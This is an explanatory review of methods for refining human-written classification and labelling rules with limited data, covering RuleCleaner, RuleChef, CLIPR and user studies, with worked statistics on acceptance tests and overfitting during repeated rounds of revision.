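Kunapuli and colleagues tested both solvers on predicting diabetes within five years, using records of 768 Pima women. They wrote six rules from published medical findings. One predicts no diabetes if glucose is at most 126, and another predicts diabetes if a family-history score is at least 0.5 and the woman is at least 31. A 40-year-old with glucose of 110 and a family-history score of 0.6 meets the conditions of both, so no classifier could follow all six rules as written.

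The uncorrected rules helped when there were only about 30 training cases, but the benefit faded as more data arrived. The methods that corrected the rules were much more accurate with few cases and also ended with lower error. The corrected family-history rule was no longer a short list of readable conditions, so to show how it had changed, the researchers sampled points around its corrected region and trained a decision tree on them. A person reviewing the tree sees only an approximation of the rule the classifier uses.

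The second test has the more realistic rules. The task was to predict from 80 features whether a tower in the strategy game Wargus would survive an attack. People first learned to make this prediction themselves and then gave advice through a graphical interface, for example that the tower falls if the attackers have at least five archers, or at least three footmen when there is no moat. With up to 100 training cases and 1,000 test cases, correcting the rules' conditions gave clearly better results than leaving the rules alone or moving only their thresholds.

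These results show that imperfect human rules can be worth correcting when data are scarce, but not whether the people who wrote the rules would have accepted the corrections. Kunapuli and colleagues left how non-specialists would interpret the corrections to future work.

### Repairing labelling functions

When a label model combines the votes of many rules, called labelling functions, the user can't easily see which rule caused a wrong label. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* describes RuleCleaner, a program that repairs the functions using a few dozen texts with known labels. It treats choosing which votes to change and rewriting the rules as separate problems.

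An integer program answers the first question. For each labelled text $i$ and function $j$, let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if the function's output changes, $e_{ij}$ be 1 if the new output is a vote rather than an abstention, and $c_{ij}$ be 1 if that vote is correct. With $m$ functions, the program solves

$$\min \sum_{i,j} m_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j c_{ij} \ge \tau_1 \sum_j e_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j e_{ij} \ge \tau_2\, m, \qquad \sum_i c_{ij} \ge \tau_3 \sum_i e_{ij}$$

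The constraints require that enough of the votes on each text are correct, that enough functions vote on it, and that each function is accurate enough across the labelled texts. The paper recommends setting all three thresholds to about 0.7. This deliberately allows some wrong votes to remain, because correcting every one would fit the functions too closely to a small sample.

Here is an example with all thresholds at 0.5. The arrows show the changes:

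| Text | True label | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Negative | Negative → positive | Positive |
| B | Negative | Abstains | Negative | Abstains → negative |
| C | Positive | Abstains → positive | Negative | Abstains |

Each text needs at least one change, so three is the minimum. (The paper uses the same starting votes and gives the minimum as four, but these three changes satisfy all its constraints.)

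The repair step then rewrites each function to produce the chosen outputs. It adds conditions one at a time, such as whether the text contains a certain word, until every labelled text gets its assigned output. Each time, it picks the condition that best separates texts that need different outputs. A repair exists whenever these texts differ in at least one word, as different texts normally do. Finding the repair with the fewest new conditions is computationally hard, so this step uses a fast heuristic that doesn't guarantee the minimum. On a sample of tweets, its repairs were only slightly larger than the smallest possible ones. An exhaustive search exceeded its ten-minute limit with only ten labelled texts.

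Two repairs in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* show how much the result depends on the sample. One function labelled any product review containing "star" or "stars" as positive. Among four such reviews, two began with "five stars" and two with "one star", so the program added the condition that a review containing "one" is negative. This condition is sensible, but it would mislabel "five stars, one of my favourites". Another function labelled reviews containing words such as "useless" or "money" as negative. It mislabelled a review that began "yes, get it!" and praised the product as the best money the customer had spent. The repaired function labels such reviews as positive if they also contain "yes", so it would mislabel "yes, it really is useless".

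### Gains and failures

The researchers used text collections ranging from 1,945 film plots to 200,000 Amazon reviews. They used up to 150 labelled texts to repair functions that another program, Witan, had generated, then ran Snorkel again. Accuracy improved on eight of nine datasets, often with very small samples, and also on eight of nine when GPT-4 had written the functions. One GPT-4 function marked a text message as genuine if it contained words such as "call" or "message", which are common in spam, and the repair corrected this.

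Building these samples takes more human effort than their sizes suggest, because half of the texts in each were ones that Snorkel had labelled wrongly. If Snorkel is right 90% of the time, a person has to check about 100 texts to find ten errors, so a balanced sample of 20 requires labelling about five times as many texts as it contains.

The benefit also depends heavily on how the votes are combined:

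| Method for combining votes | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MeTaL | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| FlyingSquid | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.5% | 69.0% |

A user of MeTaL could gain 14.7 points by switching to a majority vote, without labelling or repairing anything. Repairing the functions as well would add only 0.5 points. The large gains in the table may therefore come mostly from making the functions easier for certain label models to combine, which is a reason to try majority vote first.

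Repaired functions also grow quickly. With 20 labelled texts, the average function for spam messages had about 14 nodes (conditions and labels), and with 40 it had about 25. Size grew more slowly than the sample, which the paper takes as a sign that the repairs do not overfit. But size alone can't establish this, since a small tree can also contain an accidental condition like the one about "yes". Accuracy on the whole dataset is better evidence, but the paper acknowledges that it can't guarantee this accuracy because the program treats the label model as a black box. The paper also warns that high thresholds can lead to overfitting.

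For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to repair the same functions. On fake news, its repairs raised accuracy from 71% to 81%, while RuleCleaner's raised it to 92%. On Amazon reviews, GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, and RuleCleaner raised it to 77%. But GPT-4 Turbo usually kept the meaning of a function, for example by adding "negotiations" to one that looked for "talks". RuleCleaner can turn a function that detects complaints into one that also detects praise, so its repaired functions, though more accurate, may be harder for the people who wrote them to recognise.

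Labelling the texts directly with a language model, GPT-4o, was the most accurate method on six of seven datasets, at a total cost of $254. The exception was a specialised task about chemicals and proteins, where the repaired functions reached 37.9% and GPT-4o 27.4%. The paper calls the cost prohibitive, but many organisations would pay more for an expert's time. The repairs make most sense when a user needs readable rules or has too many texts for a large model to label.

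### Before accepting a repair

A user should first check how many labelled cases support each change. A single review was enough to add the word "yes" to a rule. *Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (2026) describes *Rule Bank*, a method that proposes rules for correcting automatically written scan reports and searches for their thresholds. It checks whether each rule has enough supporting cases, improves the reports, and changes statements about abnormalities correctly. A language model then reviews whether the remaining rules are medically plausible, so a doctor would still have good reason to read them.

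The user should also test the repair on cases that played no part in it, and look separately at those whose label changes. Suppose a repair changes 12 labels in the test data, correcting 7 and spoiling 5. If each change were equally likely to correct or spoil a label, the repair would do at least this well 39% of the time. It would correct 11 or more just 0.3% of the time. The difference between these two results could be too small to notice in overall accuracy on thousands of cases.

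The cases used to test a repaired rule should not be too similar to those used to repair it, since the rule may merely store old answers. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, the researchers repeated their experiment with corrections from only half of the clinical trials and checked the system's accuracy on the other half. A lender could likewise repair a rule with applications from some branches and test it on applications from others.

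Repeating the repair on a different sample shows whether the correction is stable. If one run moves the income limit to 3.4 and another to 3.6, the lender has learned something about its past decisions. But if one run changes the income limit and another changes the age limit, as happened with the two DNA regions, the data don't determine which part of the rule is wrong. Training a model without the rule is also useful, because a repaired rule may not be worth keeping if the model does at least as well without it.

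The person who wrote the rule should then see the old and new versions together, with some of the cases they treat differently. This is the easiest way to catch a condition that fits the sample but makes no sense. The system for clinical trials stores each learned rule with a record of its validation, so a later reviewer can see what evidence supported it.

All these methods assume that the labels are right when the rule and the data disagree. If an Irish lender had entered the new income limit in 2023 and trained on loans from 2022, the optimiser would have moved the correct rule back towards the old limit. A threshold set by a regulator should therefore stay fixed, with $\delta = 0$, while the officers' rules of thumb can move.

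## Repeated rounds of human correction

A person who reads the rules can catch errors that automatic correction misses, such as a limit fitted to outdated records, and can keep correcting the rules as long as the results justify the time. The intensive-care pilot in Leiden stopped after one round of objections, so we don't know whether more rounds would have helped.

### One round, step by step

Most systems repeat much the same steps. For the mortgage lender, a round might go like this:

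1. The program shows a loan officer the current rules and some applications that they get wrong.
2. The officer edits a rule, rejects it, or explains in a sentence what is wrong with it.
3. The program updates the rule set, and may adjust other rules as well.
4. It compares the old and new versions on applications that played no part in the edit.
5. It keeps the new version if that version passes an acceptance test, such as making no more errors than the old one. Otherwise it goes back to the old version.

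Correcting a rule can raise accuracy only by as much as the rule's errors lower it. If a rule covers 4% of applications and is wrong about a quarter of them, a perfect correction raises accuracy by one percentage point. When users correct the worst rules first, later rounds have less to gain, but each round still takes time and can break something that worked.

Sometimes there is little to correct even at the start. Srinivasan and Menzies recruited specialists to review 61 rules that a language model had written about configuring software. The specialists approved 47, changed 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. Two of them reviewed the same eight rules. Each approved six, but one changed two and the other was unsure about two. More rounds with either specialist would not necessarily have brought their rule sets closer together.

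### A fault that someone can describe

A single round can achieve a lot if someone can say exactly what is wrong. *RuleChef* describes a program in which a language model writes text-matching patterns and revises them in response to errors and comments. In the main test, the patterns had to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The developers read the learned rules, picked three with visible faults and wrote one sentence about each. One sentence told the program never to match patterns like "1432/03" as quantities, because they are case numbers. The update took 92 seconds, with these results:

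| Type of information | Fault described | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Matches case numbers | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes, such as case numbers | Misses some application numbers | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Persons | Mistakes abbreviations for initials | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates | None | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic attributes, such as nationality | None | 40.4 | 37.7 |

The developers saw results vary by about 3 points between repeated runs. The gain for quantities is far larger than that, but the gains for codes and persons are not clearly larger, so another run of the same update might not reproduce them.

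Nobody had criticised the rules for demographic attributes, but their score fell. Finished rules always give the same output for the same text, so the update must have caused the drop as a side effect, although another run of the update might not have. A developer who checked only the three criticised types would have missed it. An acceptance test on the overall score could also miss it, because the gain for quantities would offset the loss.

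The fault in the quantity rule was hard to find from scores alone. On the development data, the rule had matched only two passages, both correctly. The program accounts for such small samples with the Wilson bound, a cautious lower estimate of a rule's precision. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bound is 34% for a rule with 2 correct matches out of 2, and 89% for one with 95 out of 100. A low bound gives the developer reason to distrust the rule, but identifying the fault takes a reader who knows what case numbers look like.

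### When the rules cannot express the correction

A text pattern can easily exclude two numbers separated by a slash, but it is harder to write one that distinguishes a person's initials from other abbreviations. This may be why the comment on persons had so little effect.

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, observed this difficulty with real users. They asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments on videos about gun control. Each participant first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. They wrote keyword rules with one, labelled examples with another, and wrote instructions for a language model with the third. The researchers scored each participant's filters against that person's 100 labels every 30 seconds.

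| Lead in F1 | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions over keyword rules | 0.155 | 0.133 | 0.105 |
| Instructions over labelled examples | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.141 |

Instructions worked best, but participants using them reached 95% of their peak F1 after about five minutes on average. Keyword rules started lower but kept improving, which narrowed the gap.

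The keyword rules improved almost entirely by catching more unwanted comments. Their precision fell during the first five minutes and then stayed level. Participants found it harder to make existing rules more exact, so they tended to add rules for new kinds of comments. New rules can raise recall, but they don't remove existing false alarms.

Participants could often see which keyword had caused an error but not how to fix it, because the same word was harmless in other contexts. One participant, who wanted to remove personal attacks against an organisation, combined a list of insults with a list of organisations. A rule that requires a word from each list also matches text in which the insult isn't aimed at the organisation, and adding more words to the lists in another round would not have solved this.

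In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, two oncologists reviewed seven learned rules that predicted unplanned medical visits from symptoms patients had entered in an app. For the rules about pain and fever, they suggested a blood test for infection before raising an alarm. The suggestion is sensible, but the data contained no such test results, so the researchers could not check whether it would help.

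Sometimes the user can add a missing feature. In *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System to Ease Iterative Feedback*, Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018) describe a program that lets users calculate new columns, such as the ratio of loan to income, while the search for rules continues. Users can also accept, reject or propose rules, look at misclassified cases, and undo earlier decisions.

Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2020), in *GIMO*, report how this program performed at a software company. The rules had to identify code changes that reviewers could skip because nobody would have commented on them. The researchers compared the rules built with experts' feedback with rules the same program found by itself:

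| Measure | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the rule set | 40 | 184 |
| Reviewers' remarks missed (weighted) | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Code changes skipped | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| Code changes skipped, weighted by lines of code | 23.2% | 5.0% |

With feedback, reviewers would skip more than four times as many lines of code as without it, but miss slightly more remarks. The experts finished the rules before the company produced the test data, so they could not have adjusted the rules to fit it.

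The study covers one company and one finished rule set, and Baum and colleagues can't tell which kinds of feedback helped. Users could also change the goal of the search, whereas the version without feedback always optimized for precision, which the researchers suspect led it to overfit. A better goal might therefore have produced part of the gain without any comments on the rules.

### A rule worth correcting

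Automatic refinement worked best when a rule had the right features and only its thresholds were wrong. People also seem to need a useful starting point. In the cancer study, an expert first wrote alarm conditions without seeing any learned rules, and these conditions detected none of the recorded events. The learned rules also performed poorly, detecting 6 of 32 critical situations in the test data and raising 122 false alarms. But the oncologists could understand the learned rules and found six of the seven reasonable, so they had something to improve.

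Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, tested how much direct editing adds to correcting labels. Their program, Rapid, uses existing vision models to list what an image contains, and learns rules from those lists. It starts with three labelled images. In each round, the user checks the labels of three more images, chosen partly because the rules disagree about them, and can edit one clause of a rule. The table gives the best accuracy and the number of rounds needed to reach it:

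| Task | Editing and label correction | Editing only | Label correction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 85.3% (4 rounds) | 85.3% (4) | 85.3% (21) |
| Bird species | 86.1% (13) | 86.1% (19) | 66.7% (13) |
| Occupations | 88.3% (12) | 88.3% (11) | 81.7% (27) |
| Traffic scenes | 83.3% (12) | 83.3% (8) | 73.8% (10) |

Without editing, the program needed 17 more rounds for glaucoma and lost between 7 and 19 points of accuracy on the other tasks.

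The user was a script that always edited correctly. The researchers had written a good set of rules in advance, and in each round the script replaced the first clause that differed from them, so with enough rounds the program was bound to arrive at the prepared rules. When the script edited only rules, longer final rules took more rounds: 4 rounds for 2 clauses, 8 for 7, 11 for 10, and 19 for 29. On two tasks, adding label corrections slowed the process, because the program relearned its rules from the new labels and moved away from the prepared ones.

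The experiment therefore mostly measures how quickly someone who already knows the answer can enter it one clause at a time. A real expert may not know the answer and will sometimes make mistakes. Rapid is sensitive to mistakes because its rules must fit every labelled image, and the researchers warn that one wrong label can produce a nonsensical rule.

People struggle more without an answer key. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people at a university to write and edit rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease, with accuracy displayed. Most revised their rules several times, moving thresholds and adding features, but they often failed to reach an accuracy they were happy with. One abandoned her rules after four rounds and started again. Help choosing thresholds was among the most common requests.

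Many participants also preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over more accurate ones. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". For these users, a round of correction that made the rules easier to justify could be worthwhile even if it didn't improve accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then built a tool that adjusts thresholds and can reorganise the rules when the user asks for help. In a study with 43 people, users who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and the model matched their views more closely. Users with automatic help needed fewer edits and less time than those without it. It therefore seems sensible for people to decide which features matter and how they fit together, and for the program to suggest the thresholds.

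### Deciding whether to keep a revision

An acceptance test can matter more than the number of rounds. *RuleChef* compares several ways of revising rules automatically, without human comments. "Format" in the table means information with a regular form, such as dates and case numbers, and "meaning" covers names, places and the like:

| Procedure | F1, format | F1, meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules once | 74.2 | 7.4 |
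| Revise without an acceptance test | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Keep only revisions that pass on held-out data | 83.5 | 44.4 |
| Also let a language model steer, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 |
| The same with 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 |

Without the acceptance test, revision made the rules for formatted information worse because they overfit the errors the program had seen. Going from three rounds to eight raised the score for meaning by 12 points but the score for format by less than 1, because the rules for formatted information were already good after three rounds. These are single runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

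The program keeps a revision if F1 on the held-out data doesn't fall or if precision rises. A revision that finds far fewer true cases can therefore pass if it is slightly more precise.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, also use a test to decide when to ask for feedback. Their system, CLIPR, chooses between actions on a user's behalf, such as which drink to bring. It first interviews the user and writes rules like "always serve drinks cold". The user then tells it whether each choice was right. At regular intervals, the system compares the accuracy $a$ of the latest batch of choices with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all batches so far. It considers asking a question only if

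$$\mu - a > 1.5\,\sigma$$

Suppose the first four batches were 90%, 80%, 90% and 80% accurate, and the fifth is 60% accurate. The average is now 80% and the standard deviation about 11 points, so the limit is about 16 points. The fifth batch is 20 points below average, so the system considers asking a question. If the fifth batch were 75% accurate, the average would be 83% and the limit 9 points, and its 8-point shortfall would not be enough to prompt a question.

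A language model then judges whether the errors point to a gap in the rules, what to ask, and whether the answer calls for a change. The system adopts the new rules only if they are at least as accurate as the old ones on the choices made since the last update.

This spares the user many questions, but it can miss rules that are wrong at a steady rate. The first check always allows a question, but after that such rules may never prompt one because they cause no sudden drop. The acceptance test also includes the choices that led to the revision, so it is better at preventing damage than at showing that the new rules will work on new cases. Because the record restarts after each accepted update, a later revision can undo an earlier correction without failing the test.

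Hyk and Saisubramanian evaluated the acceptance test with a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers. Across three datasets, the system accepted 8 of 33 proposed updates, and accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than without the test.

In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for a system that used the interview transcript without turning it into rules. In unfamiliar situations, the scores were much closer, at 87.3% and 85.3%. These figures cover the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the later questions added to the first interview. The researchers also used a fixed set of preferences for all the systems, so they didn't test what happens when people change their minds.

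CLIPR assumes that preferences don't change. If they do, its acceptance test can reject a correct new rule because it disagrees with old choices, just as loans from 2022 would count against the new Irish income limit. After a policy change, a lender therefore has to test a revision on cases decided under the new policy, or have someone relabel old cases.

Most proposed revisions may not be worth keeping. *AskALCF* (2026) reports on changes to a program that diagnoses faults in a help system for supercomputer users. The team compared the program's diagnoses with those of experts, and kept three of twelve proposed changes. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 exchanges, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 exchanges that the team had not used to propose or select changes. The team also ran a control without a real change and repeated some runs, to see how much the score varies by itself.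 These checks are useful because each of the 52 exchanges counts for almost two percentage points.

### Why later rounds look better than they are

If a developer uses the same validation data in every round, the score can rise even though the rules aren't improving. Suppose a rule set is right about 160 of 200 validation cases, or 80%. Each round changes the labels of four borderline cases, and each change is as likely to spoil a correct label as to correct a wrong one. These revisions are worthless, but chance alone gives the following results:

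| Labels corrected | Labels spoiled | Change in score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +4 | 6% |
| 3 | 1 | +2 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 25% |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 6% |

If the developer keeps only revisions that raise the score, each round adds 0.75 correct cases on average. After 20 rounds, each on different cases, the score rises by about 15 cases, from 80% to 87.5%. Accuracy on new cases stays at 80%, because on those cases the revisions cause as many errors as they fix.

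An acceptance test that only requires the score not to fall would accept 69% of these worthless revisions. Requiring a gain of four cases would accept only 6%, but would also reject many small, real improvements. More data also helps. With 2,000 validation cases and 40 changed labels per round, 20 rounds would inflate the score by about 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.5. The safest check is a separate test set that nobody uses until the revisions are finished.

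People can make the same mistake when they edit rules while watching a score. In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) asked engineers to build rules that find sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. Four engineers used RulesLearner, a tool that shows learned rules and lets users select and edit them, and two wrote rules from scratch. The training sentences came from 149 IBM contracts, and the test sentences came from 11 contracts of other companies.

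| Method | F1 on other companies' contracts |
|---|---|
| Four engineers editing learned rules | 0.55, 0.39, about 0.35, and 0.11 |
| Engineer with similar experience, writing from scratch | 0.22 |
| Engineer with over ten years' experience, writing from scratch | 0.56 |
| Neural network | 0.36 to 0.44, depending on its size |

The engineer who scored 0.11 had reached 0.78 on the training contracts. She could see her training score throughout and had not worked with this category before. Yang and colleagues suspect she built her rules mainly around the training data. The change of companies probably also explains part of the drop, but an engineer who knew the subject better could have recognised rules that would work only at IBM.

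The study offers some evidence that rules built jointly by people and programs generalise better. One engineer clearly beat the neural network, another matched it, and three of the four beat the colleague with similar experience who started from nothing. The paper also reports that the joint rules beat the network by 35.58% to 43.72%, but these figures are identical to the network's own F1 scores and are probably a mistake. The study doesn't report a score for the learned rules before anyone edited them, so we can't tell how much the editing added.

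Combining the rules of three engineers gave an F1 of 0.55 in three of the four combinations and 0.42 in the other. Each engineer is in exactly three combinations, so the high scores may be due only to the engineer who reached 0.55 alone. A team that can't tell in advance who its best editor is might still benefit from pooling rules.

### When to stop

These results suggest that another round is most likely to help if someone can point to a specific fault, the faulty rule is partly right, the available features can express the correction, and there are fresh cases to test it on. If any of these conditions is not met, a different step is usually a better use of the person's time.

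If the officer feels some decisions are wrong but can't say why, labelling examples may work better than editing rules. The participants who filtered YouTube comments found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive and hard to define. If a rule has nothing useful in it, deleting it is quicker than repairing it. If the features can't express the correction, someone has to add a column or leave those cases to human judgement. If there are no fresh cases, the lender can collect new decisions before revising the rules again.

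A developer can also set a stopping point in advance, for example after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. The limit should account for the size of the test set, since a small one may not show a real improvement. After stopping, the lender can keep the current rules in use, check a sample of decisions each month, and call the officer back when errors increase or the policy changes.
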